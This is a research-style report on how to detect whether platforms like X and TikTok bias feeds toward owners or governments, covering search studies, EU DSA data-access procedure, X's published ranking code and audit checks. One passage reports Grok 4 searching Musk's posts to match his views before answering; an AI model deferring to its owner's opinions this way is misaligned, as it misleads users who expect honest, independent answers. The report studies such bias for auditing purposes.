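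These are good objections, but they don't explain the whole gap. The 2008 spike came before Instagram too, so it can't have added posts there directly. If people had posted about Tibet at a steady rate, Instagram's 13 years against TikTok's six would raise the expected ratio from 2 to a little over 4, far below 37.7. Platform age is an even weaker explanation for Ukraine, because most of those posts presumably date from after Russia's invasion in 2022, when both platforms were huge. Differences between the platforms' users could still explain a lot of the gap.

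A more basic problem is that hashtag totals measure how much people post and how much the platform leaves up, not how often TikTok shows the posts, so they can't support a conclusion about promotion or demotion. The institute's most striking number also looks unreliable. It found more than 225 million TikTok posts under one hashtag supporting Kashmir, about ten times its total for all its political hashtags, and doubted that this could happen without TikTok's consent. A spam campaign or a counting error seems at least as likely.

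#### Searching from new accounts

Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, some of them from the same institute, created 24 accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025). All the accounts had American IP addresses and a stated age of 16. In the first two weeks of July 2024, the researchers searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen", aiming to collect the first 300 videos for each term on each platform. Two analysts classified each of the 3,435 videos as favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, unfavourable, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements.

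TikTok returned a smaller share of unfavourable videos than either rival for all four terms. It also usually returned more irrelevant ones, which would fit an attempt to distract users. But it did not consistently return more favourable videos, and for "Xinjiang" it returned fewer than both rivals.

The team checked whether popularity explained this by comparing the number of favourable and unfavourable videos with the average likes and comments each kind received.

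| Platform | Favourable videos per unfavourable one | Likes for an unfavourable video compared with a favourable one |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 3 | Nearly 4 times as many |
| Instagram | About 0.5 | About 5 times as many |
| YouTube | About 1 | About 2 to 3 times as many |

TikTok's search returned mostly videos favourable to China, although unfavourable ones got more likes per video. Finkelstein and colleagues took this as strong evidence that TikTok suppresses criticism of China, but it isn't, because likes per video don't show how many videos of each kind exist. Suppose TikTok has 1,000 cheerful travel videos about Xinjiang with 100 likes each, and 50 critical ones with 400 likes each. A search that returned the 300 most-liked videos would show all 50 critical ones and 250 travel ones. Favourable videos would outnumber critical ones by five to one, even though each critical video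 had four times as many likes and TikTok had suppressed nothing.

The second design fixes many of the first one's problems. It measures what a user would see, runs all the searches within the same two weeks and gives every viewer the same age. Older videos could still appear on Instagram and YouTube, but the team recorded upload dates, so the comparison could be limited to recent ones. The design does not show whether TikTok hides critical videos or simply has fewer of them. A visibility check could help to settle that. Researchers would list critical videos from another source, such as the accounts of Uyghur and Tibetan groups, then use new accounts to search for each of them and for travel videos of similar age from accounts of similar size.

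#### Six search terms in Polish

In *Algorithm Manipulation*, Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026) adapted this design for Poland. From July to October 2025, they searched TikTok in Polish twice a week, using three accounts for each term, and classified the first 20 results, nearly 9,600 in total.

| Search term | Pro-China | Critical | Neutral | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 59% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
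| Tibet | 45% | 1% | 40% | 14% |
| Tiananmen Square massacre | 6% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Human rights in China | 35% | 34% | 1% | 30% |
| Re-education camps in China | 1% | 10% | 0% | 89% |

The massacre is among the most heavily censored subjects in China, so a platform that enforced Chinese censorship abroad would be expected to hide content about it first. Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that TikTok may leave this content visible as a "safety valve" to deflect accusations of bias. That could be true, but if pro-China results count as evidence of manipulation and critical results as evidence of a cover-up, no result could count against the theory.

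The wording of the searches explains part of the pattern. People who write "massacre" have usually taken a side, while "Xinjiang" and "Tibet" are also places to visit, and travel videos made up more than half the results for both. The results for re-education camps are more suspicious, since 89% were about subjects such as travel, weight loss and recycling. But there may be very few Polish videos about the camps, and the study did not check this by running the same search on YouTube or Instagram. The study acknowledges that it can't determine whether the algorithm or the large number of propaganda channels produced the results.

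### Language models as moderators

Platforms increasingly use language models to judge posts, as X does with Grok. A model could pick up its owner's views from its training examples, from the standing instructions the company gives it (the system prompt), or from material it looks up.

The last of these happened in public in July 2025, days after Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4. In *Grok* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the chatbot for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched X for what Musk had posted on the subject. Other users had noticed the same behaviour, and Willison reproduced it on his first attempt.

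The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's views. xAI explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match it. xAI changed the system prompt to stop this, wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model. If this explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner without being told to, and its results can be truly biased, against the company's stated policy, without anyone intending it.

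This was a chatbot answering a provocative question, which doesn't show that Grok looks up Musk's views when it labels posts. A model without a search tool couldn't look them up, though it might still have learned to favour him in training. Researchers can test for that with paired texts, which work like matched posts except that both versions go directly to the model for labelling. This is cheap enough to do thousands of times and doesn't expose the public to unpleasant material.

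Researchers could write 500 critical and 500 approving posts about an unnamed technology executive. They could insert Musk's name and then the names of 20 other executives, and record how often the model labels the posts "low quality" with each name.

| Type of post | Musk | Average for the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12% | 8% |
| Approving | 5% | 7% |

The model is 4 percentage points harsher on criticism of Musk than on criticism of the others, and 2 points more lenient on praise. The protection he receives is the difference between these:

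(12 − 8) − (5 − 7) = 6 percentage points

Subtracting the result for praise removes the effect of any general dislike of posts that mention Musk. The researchers can check whether 6 points is unusual by ranking Musk's result against those of the 20 other executives, as they would rank his engagement figures against those of comparison accounts.

The posts have to be equally plausible for every name. A complaint about exploding rockets makes sense for Musk but is absurd for the head of a software company, so a model that judges accuracy could correctly label the two versions differently.

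## Getting platform data by legal right

X could use its own records to answer many of the questions that outside tests leave open, such as how many of Musk's extra views in the summer of 2024 came from "For You" and how many of those viewers followed him. Researchers long depended on companies' goodwill even for convenient access to public posts, and much of that goodwill has gone. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for studying public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about 10% of the population, to give researchers access to data.

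### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply to the platform, which must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. Under Article 40(4), which covers non-public data, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides who qualifies as a vetted researcher and then demands the data from the platform on the researcher's behalf.

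The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions for both routes. All researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need to study a systemic risk, meaning one of the harms listed in Article 34 of the DSA. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. According to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research in the public interest. A newsroom like The Markup would probably need an academic partner to become vetted, but it could apply for public data by itself.

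Public data is enough for some tests of owner bias. With complete view counts for Musk and a hundred comparison accounts, a researcher could look for a structural break without collecting the figures post by post. But public counts don't show why the system ranked a post where it did. This limit also matters for the application, because Coimisiún na Meán, in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, tells researchers to consider first whether public data would meet their needs. An applicant who has already found an unexplained jump in the public figures can easily show why public data isn't enough.

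### From application to data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a delegated act that fills in the details of Article 40(4), sets out a six-step procedure for getting non-public data. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October.

1. The researchers apply through an online portal. They describe the data, explain why they need it and for which dates, and set out the risks to privacy and security. They also prove their affiliation and declare their funding. A project that compares three platforms needs three applications.
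2. A regulator makes an initial assessment. Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country, which passes the application on with its opinion, or directly to the regulator where the platform has its European base. The second regulator makes the decision in either case. For most large platforms, including X and TikTok, that is Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to accept or reject the application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it accepts, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the dates and conditions of access, and publishes a summary on the portal.
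4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* puts the maximum for this stage, including the regulator's decision, at 30 days.
5. A platform that dislikes the decision has five working days to ask for mediation. The regulator can refuse. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the request to choose a mediator and start, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The platform pays, and the outcome does not bind the regulator.
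6. The platform provides the data, along with whatever documentation the researchers need to understand it, and notifies the regulator within three working days.

If every stage ran to its limit, the researchers would wait 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. A court case could add to that. According to Matheson, a law firm that advises companies on the procedure, a platform that disputes that a researcher is entitled to any data may need to challenge the reasoned request in the Irish courts.

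#### Trade secrets and security

An owner's secret multiplier is almost by definition confidential information, so a platform would probably rely on the second ground for changes. The delegated act limits this defence by requiring the regulator to consider whether the danger is real, how serious the harm would be and how far the access conditions already reduce it. A recital in the act's preamble adds that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, not to refuse access automatically.

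The usual way to reduce the danger is a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers can analyse the data but can't take it away. Its operator must give each researcher a personal login, record their access and supply enough computing power. The platform may run this system itself, but researchers studying owner bias should ask for an outside operator. Otherwise the company they are investigating would have a record of their work during the study.

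Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. According to Coimisiún na Meán's guide, vetted researchers may not reuse the data for another project or share it with anyone outside their own application, including peer reviewers. If a team reported that X multiplied Musk's scores by three, sceptics would have to trust the result or apply for the same data. The team could at least register its plan in advance and publish its analysis code, so that a second team could repeat the work exactly.

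### Framing owner bias as a systemic risk

Applicants have to describe the harm that owner bias could do, because Article 34 doesn't mention owners. The harms it lists include the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being.

Political bias fits best, since a feed tilted towards the owner's candidate could clearly affect an election. Hidden demotion of the owner's critics fits freedom of expression and information, and possibly non-discrimination. Bias that serves a business interest is harder to place. Slowing links to a competitor harms consumers a little, and consumer protection is on the list, but an applicant would have a stronger case by showing that the slowed sites include news organisations. If the owner only wanted more attention for their own posts, the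 bias would be even harder to place, unless those posts were about politics.

Article 34 helps applicants because it concerns effects. An applicant needs only a plausible case that the system may be producing a harmful disparity, not the whole chain of six claims that leads from a disparity to an intention. The applicant doesn't have to accuse the owner of anything, and an accusatory application would probably do worse. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) ask whether the procedure suits forensic investigations at all.

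The applicants requested TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which paid influencers and live streams seemed to have helped some candidates. They described this as a risk to civic discourse and elections, and noted that the European Commission was already investigating TikTok over it. The Irish regulator found that they failed five of the seven conditions for vetted researchers. The five reasons they list don't include the systemic risk, so that part of the application presumably passed. This is some evidence that regulators will accept a risk to elections as grounds for requesting data.

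A platform's risk assessment can also support an application, because very large platforms have to publish one every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of these reports that gives page references. If a company has written that its recommender system could affect elections, it can't easily call the same risk far-fetched when a researcher wants to measure it. But Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, observe that companies blame users' behaviour in these reports much more readily than the platform's design. An applicant is therefore unlikely to find a report that lists the owner as a risk.

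### When stated policy becomes binding

Two other articles of the DSA require platforms to publish policies that their conduct can be checked against. Article 27 requires them to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria for suggesting a post and the reasons for those criteria's relative importance. Article 14 requires them to list the restrictions they place on users' content, including the tools they use for moderation, and to enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

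Article 27 applies to a boost, because a boost changes ranking without restricting anyone. Article 14 applies to removal, demotion and link blocking. It should also cover selective leniency, since a platform that exempts the owner's friends from a rule is not enforcing that rule objectively.

The disclosure rules in the EU's Digital Services Act make it easier to show that a practice contradicts stated policy. X's help page never promised that all links would open equally fast, which weakened the case that slowing some links in 2023 contradicted its policy. If X delayed a competitor's links for European users today, researchers could cite its silence as evidence that the delay was an undisclosed restriction. Disclosing a boost only in published code would also be a poor defence, because Article 27 requires plain language.

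The weak point in Article 27 is the word "main", because a company could argue that a multiplier for one account among hundreds of millions is a detail. The counterargument is that a criterion is significant if it determines much of what people see. In the feeds that Milli and colleagues recorded in February 2023, before the DSA bound Twitter, Musk's posts took up about 8% of the places in the ranked feed. A multiplier with that effect would be hard to dismiss as minor, but one that raised an owner's share from 1% to 1.5% might well not count as "main".

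Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards profiling. Researchers can use the unprofiled feed as a comparison. But an account multiplier needs no data about the user, so an owner's boost could operate in both feeds, and the comparison would then miss it.

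### A model request

The German federal election of February 2025 would be a good subject for a data request, because X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed the AfD on 20 December 2024 and X has its European base in Ireland. A request about the election could express the suspicion of owner bias in terms that a regulator can approve.

| Part of the request | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure whether X's recommender system changed the reach of Elon Musk's account in Germany before the federal election, in ways that users' engagement does not explain |
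| Systemic risk | Negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes |
| Dates | 22 November 2024 to 23 February 2025, which includes four weeks before the endorsement |
| Accounts | Musk's account and 30 others, chosen by their followers and posting rates on 21 November 2024. Ten also supported the AfD |
| Exposure log | For 20,000 randomly chosen users in Germany, each occasion on which the system scored a post by one of the 31 accounts for "For You": the time, the post's position (or that it was not shown), whether the user followed the author, the predicted reactions, and the score before and after adjustments |
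| Account-level multipliers | Every multiplier, label, list or exemption that applied to any of the 31 accounts, with its value and dates |
| Change log | Every change to ranking weights, filters or account lists that affected these accounts in Germany, with its date, time and description |
| Experiment log | The design and results of every test that measured the effect of a ranking change on the reach of any of these accounts |
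| Access | A secure environment run by a third party, with random codes in place of users' names |

The two scores in the exposure log are the most useful data. Dividing the score after adjustments by the score before them gives the total adjustment to each post. For the owner's clip in the earlier ranking example, the ratio is 3. If Musk's posts had a typical ratio of 3 and the other 30 accounts had ratios close to 1, the system was boosting him, even if the list of multipliers showed no such boost. The log has to include posts that the system scored but did not show, because a demoted post often drops out of the feed.

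Equal ratios would not fully rule out bias toward Musk. The system might retrieve his posts as candidates more often than other people's, so the researchers should also check how many users' feeds each post was scored for. The predicted reactions to his posts could also still reflect an earlier boost, as Amazon's sales reflected search seeding.

The experiment log could provide the most direct evidence of cause and effect. Companies often run A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a change while the rest keep the old version. If X had tested a new ranking rule this way and Musk's reach had doubled among users who got it, the rule would be the cause, because only chance decided who got it.

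The regulator can also use each detail in the request to answer a question it has to ask. A sample of 20,000 users would be enough to estimate, to within about 0.7 percentage points, the share of German users who saw Musk's posts, so a demand for everyone's data would be hard to justify. The comparison accounts are selected as of a date before the study period, so a boost during the campaign could not have influenced the choice.

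#### What X could object to

The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers may request, including individual exposure histories, data about recommendations, A/B test results and changelogs for moderation systems. It doesn't list account-level multipliers, but a multiplier is surely data about recommendations, and Coimisiún na Meán's guide says researchers can request any type of data that meets the conditions.

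X might say that it no longer has scores from 2024, which could well be true, since the delegated act doesn't oblige platforms to keep records in case a researcher asks for them. The request should have a fallback, such as daily view totals for each account, split by feed and by whether the viewer followed the author. A company is more likely to keep such totals, and they contain little personal data. They would show where extra views came from but not what the multiplier was. Researchers who suspect bias during an election should apply as soon as they can.

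X might also call the ranking formula a trade secret. That argument is weaker for the weights, which X published in August 2026, than for a list of favoured accounts. The researchers could offer to publish only the ratios for the 31 accounts and keep the rest confidential. Even complete records might not show who ordered a change or why.

### How vetted access has worked so far

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had obtained any data, although a Commission official said the process was improving. Regulators had still not approved any applications by 16 September, nearly 11 months after the right to see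 a platform's exposure logs took effect in practice, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes on a talk given that day by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

Goanta and Iamnitchi's rejection shows some of the reasons. They and a colleague, all at Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot for the new procedure. They had prepared their plans for storing and protecting the data to the standard that had won them research grants, but the plans were insufficient. They also had not justified the data and dates they requested, or explained what they would publish and how they would protect people's privacy. They failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in English or Irish,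 the only languages that the deciding authority, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts.

They take much of the blame themselves. They mainly advise applicants to treat an application as a legal procedure led by the university, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the start. They applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance, so later applicants should do better. But this approach favours large universities, because a small team that notices something odd during an election campaign can't assemble all those people in a week.

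Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold to help researchers work out what to ask for, but Weller described the catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers can request data that a catalogue omits, but they have to guess what exists and what the company calls it. The published code may help, because someone who has read X's code can ask for a particular filter or score by name.

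Regulators may be taking care with the first few cases, so it is too early to call the procedure a failure. Approval would not guarantee data, because no platform has yet had to answer a reasoned request, and the first to receive one may well try every ground for objection, especially if the request concerns its owner.

### The decision against X

Enforcement has gone further on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for failures in researcher access under Article 40(12), and the rest was for X's blue checkmarks and advertising library. Bekavac and Palmieri list four access failures: X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting public data independently.

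None of this is evidence that X favours Musk, because a company might obstruct researchers either to hide something or to protect sales of its data. X offered equivalent access commercially for $5,000 a month, which undermines any claim that the data was too sensitive for researchers to see.

X has since promised to screen applications faster and better, provide public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape it (collect it automatically from the site). The European Commission announced these commitments on 16 July in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of its audit measures, but the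 Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

Critics see three main gaps:

- X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying what they are appropriate to. Bekavac and Palmieri found that the research interfaces of Meta and TikTok leave out much of what users see, and nothing in the plan prevents X from doing the same.
- X's contract will no longer forbid scraping, but X has not promised to allow it. The company could still block researchers' accounts by technical means. This matters for owner bias in particular, because test accounts depend on automated collection.
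- The audit may check only that X has an application form, a fee waiver and a new contract. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data that researchers receive with the posts that users see. They note that X changed auditors after getting the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits.

The second gap probably matters most for anyone studying Musk's reach, because researchers who can collect feeds themselves don't have to trust X's interface.

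X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied on 24 September 2026 to support the company. The department accuses the Commission of trying to regulate "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description is odd because X has an Irish subsidiary and millions of European users, and the DSA applies to services offered in the EU wherever the company is based. The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and will defend the decision. If X wins, the pressure behind the action plan would probably disappear, though Article 40 itself would remain in force.

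The Commission has pursued other companies over public data too. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and the company can reply before a final decision. X's case took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. The online shop AliExpress avoided this process by making commitments on data access and other matters, which became binding in June 2025.

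### Researchers in Britain and the United States

Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a right of access for research into online safety, but the right won't exist until they use that power. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers. A British scheme might also suit research on owner bias less well than Article 40 does, because British online safety law is mostly about illegal content and the protection of children. A researcher would need to connect a biased feed to one of those, unless the scheme's rules were broader. British users can still request their own data and donate it to researchers.

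The United States has no general federal right of access for researchers. Senators have several times proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create one, but the bill has not become law. Constitutional law is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, which may leave an American owner free to favour his own posts as long as he doesn't deceive anyone about it. The same year, X persuaded a federal appeals court to block parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate certain kinds of speech.

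American and British researchers can apply under Article 40, because vetted researchers don't have to be based in the EU. They would have to study risks to Europeans, and any personal data that left the EU would need extra legal safeguards. Having to study European risks may matter little for some questions. If X's records showed a multiplier on Musk's account in Germany, and X used the same ranking code everywhere, Americans would have good reason to think it affected their feeds too.

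## Checking that auditors see the system that users get

The company under audit supplies the published code, research data and answers to test queries, so it could show auditors a different system from the one that chooses users' posts. It could also mislead them by accident, with outdated code or faulty data. To guard against both, researchers compare what the company provides with independent observations, such as feeds that test accounts have recorded or users have donated.

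### X's published code

Twitter first published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Readers quickly found a label called "author_is_elon", next to labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) explains that the code used these labels to calculate statistics, which it sent to the system Twitter used to test new features. Twitter deleted this part of the code within about a day, describing it in the title of the change as "stats collection code measuring how often Tweets from specific user groups are served".

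That explanation is probably accurate. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI later wrote that early versions of the code revealed a preference for Musk's posts, but a label used to count posts doesn't raise their scores. Counting could still have favoured Musk indirectly. As Messing notes, Twitter had historically used the testing system to decide which changes to release. If engineers who feared for their jobs dropped every change that lowered Musk's figures, the feed would gradually come to favour his posts, even without a multiplier in the code.

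Musk promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X rarely updated it. On 10 January 2026 he promised to publish all the code that recommends ordinary posts and advertisements within seven days, and to do so again every four weeks, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). X published the code ten days later, without the advertising part. The next update X lists is dated 15 May, almost four months later.

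| Release | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code, weights for likes, replies and other reactions | Trained models, training data, much of the moderation code |
| January 2026 | Code for the new ranking system | Reaction weights, trained model, training data, advertising code |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, advertising code, classifiers that label posts | Reaction weights, full-size model, training data |
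| August 2026 | Reaction weights, visibility filters, code for training the model | Real users' data and, apparently, the full-size trained model |

Anyone can run the small model from the May release. According to *Phoenix*, the documentation that came with it, X trained it on the same data as the larger model it runs for users, which is trained continuously. The sample data is about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period, so the release is better for seeing how ranking works than for studying politics. One of X's two descriptions of the small model gives it two layers, and the other gives it four. This is probably a harmless slip that anyone can settle by opening the files, but nobody outside X can check the full-size model that way.

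The small model could still help test for owner bias, because the author of a post is one of its inputs. With some changes to the code, a researcher could give it the same post under Musk's name and under 30 other names, and compare the predictions. Higher predictions for Musk would show that the model had learned to expect more engagement with his posts, whether from genuine popularity or an earlier boost.

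#### X's defence and its critics

Publishing more code than other social media companies doesn't make X's January release sufficient for an audit. Musk defended the release by saying that "No other social media companies do this", and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) agrees that X is the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation code. His point is fair, since researchers who study TikTok have no such code to examine.

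John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code X released was "redacted" and gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. X had withheld the reaction weights "for security reasons", although it had published them in 2023. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz pointed out that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased too.

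X has since answered some of this criticism by releasing a small model in May and the weights in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the August release also includes training code, but with synthetic data in place of real users' behaviour. Foroughifar's objection therefore still stands, and it is probably the most important one for owner bias. Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the code, because a model that has learned that anger keeps people on the platform will favour the populist right anyway. That would be engagement-driven skew rather than owner-directed bias, unless X trained the model in a way that contradicted its stated policy. Outsiders can't tell from the published code which of these happened.

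Code is also easy to misread. In 2023 some people thought they had found a rule that demoted posts about Ukraine, but Messing showed that the rule belonged to Twitter's live audio product. In August 2026 X gave a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5, and some readers concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes. As X pointed out the next day, the system multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action. A like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (234 / 1,000 = 0.234, compared with 0.5).

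#### Claims that the code could refute

Code that a company publishes can show bias more convincingly than it can rule bias out. X is unlikely to invent a rule in Musk's favour and publish it, so finding one would be close to proof that the rule existed. If readers find no such rule, X may not have one, or may have left it out of the published code.

| Claim | Could the published code refute it? |
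|---|---|
| A rule multiplies the scores of Musk's posts | Yes, if the code is complete and X runs it |
| A filter removes links to rival sites from recommendations | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The trained model favours Musk's posts | No, because the bias would be in what the model has learned |
| Staff demoted one of Musk's critics | No, because the code shows what a label does but not who has it |
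| Staff drop changes that reduce Musk's reach | No, because the decision happens outside the code |
| X boosted Musk in the summer of 2024 | No, because code from 2026 describes a later system |

The August code, for example, contains a label called "FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY", which according to Antipov puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Anyone can read that rule, but only X knows which posts have had the label. Some other settings depend on which experiment a user is in, so even complete code would not describe a single feed that everyone gets.

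Recorded feeds can help test whether X runs the code it publishes, because some of the rules have exact effects that can be checked. The August code drops posts more than 48 hours old. If an older post appears in a test account's "For You" feed, and it isn't an advertisement or a repost, the published code is incomplete or X is running something else. If none appears among 10,000 recorded posts, X probably applies that filter, but it could still have a secret multiplier.

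The rule against flooding offers a more relevant test. Researchers could compare Musk with accounts that post as often as he does and are as likely to appear in a feed at least once. If his posts appear three or four at a time much more often than theirs, he may be exempt from the rule.

Inspecting the running system would be more direct. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Musk promised in July to publish the whole codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to let outside reviewers confirm that X uses it. This could show whether auditors see the system that users get, but only if the reviewers could also examine the trained model and the lists of labelled accounts. Some unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, but reading the code early doesn't reveal whether X runs it.

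### Research data and users' feeds

The data that platforms provide under the Digital Services Act can also differ from what users see. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) measured the difference by comparing posts shown to two test accounts with what the platforms' official research interfaces offered. One account recorded TikTok's "For You" feed from July to November 2024, and the other recorded Instagram's Explore feed in January and February 2025. Together they collected more than 4,000 posts, mostly about the American and German elections.

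| | TikTok "For You" | Instagram Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available for a retrievable post | 17% | 42% |

The gaps are real, but most of these figures are less reliable than they look. The 50% for Instagram is based on an old rule under which Meta gave full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. According to the dates in the paper, Meta had cut the minimum to 1,000 two months before the Instagram recordings began. About 89% of the posts would have qualified under that minimum, and about 98% under the minimum of 100 that Meta introduced in November 2025.

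The figures for data fields count everything that the platform sends to a browser. The 17% for TikTok comes from other researchers, who had found in July 2023 that its interface offered 32 of 186 fields. The 42% (100 of 236 fields) comes from a single Instagram post. Many of the missing fields may be useless, but the names of others suggest that they record limits on sharing or warnings on a post, which would be what researchers need to study demotion. Bekavac and Mayer had to guess what these fields mean, because the platforms don't document them.

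When measuring owner bias, which posts are missing from the research data matters more than how many. Suppose 5 of the 100 posts in an Explore feed come from the owner, and the research interface excludes 49 others because their accounts have too few followers. The owner's posts are then 5 of the remaining 51, so a researcher who trusted the interface would put the owner's share at almost 10% instead of the 5% that users saw.

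Missing posts can also hide bias, especially in moderation. When Bekavac and Mayer looked again for the TikTok posts in their study in February and March 2025, between 18% and 23% were gone. Disappearances on that scale could account for most of the gap in the TikTok data. Some users had presumably deleted their posts or made them private, but TikTok gives no reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many it removed. At least a third of the missing posts had been played more than 100,000 times. Both platforms also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that later disappear from the research data, so testing for selective removal requires recordings made independently of the research interface.

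Delays in research data make sudden changes harder to study. TikTok says that the view counts in its research data can be up to ten days old, so a jump in the owner's views could appear there more than a week late. New videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the data, and videos that TikTok removes before then are never included. The data also excludes live streams.

These results come from only two accounts, so another user's feed could give different percentages, but the method is cheap and easy to repeat. If X provides free public data in January 2027, as it has promised, researchers could record a few hundred feeds and check whether posts by Musk, his allies and his critics are equally likely to be retrievable.

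### Inconsistent answers to test queries

A regulator might also question a platform's system directly, for example by submitting 200 posts and asking which it would hide. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that answers from a single source can't establish that a company is honest. A dishonest company that wants to appear fair could give exactly the same answers as an honest company with a fair system, so submitting 2,000 posts instead of 200 doesn't help.

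A second source makes a false answer detectable, because the company's answers then have to match what users experience. Researchers can publish the same posts on the platform, check from test accounts which ones are visible, and calculate

disagreement rate = posts on which the two sources differ / posts compared

An honest company won't score exactly zero. A test account might miss a post because of a slow connection, or the platform might change its decision between the two checks. If honest answers disagree with the test accounts at a rate q, and the company has altered a share γ of its answers, the expected rate is

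expected disagreement = γ × (1 − q) + (1 − γ) × q

Suppose all 200 posts mock the platform's owner, and the company's answers differ from what the test accounts see for 28 of them (14%). To estimate the noise, the researchers check the same posts with two separate sets of test accounts, which disagree 5% of the time. If the company answered honestly, about 10 answers should differ, and more than 15 would be unusual. Solving the equation for γ gives (0.14 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.10, so about one answer in ten was false.

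The estimate of the noise has to come from outside the company, because otherwise the company could dismiss the evidence by declaring that 14% was normal. The researchers should also repeat the test with 200 posts that mock another executive. If the disagreement rate were again 14%, that would suggest that the interface is unreliable in general. A rate of 5% would mean that the company's answers are wrong mainly when the posts concern its owner, which is much more suspicious.

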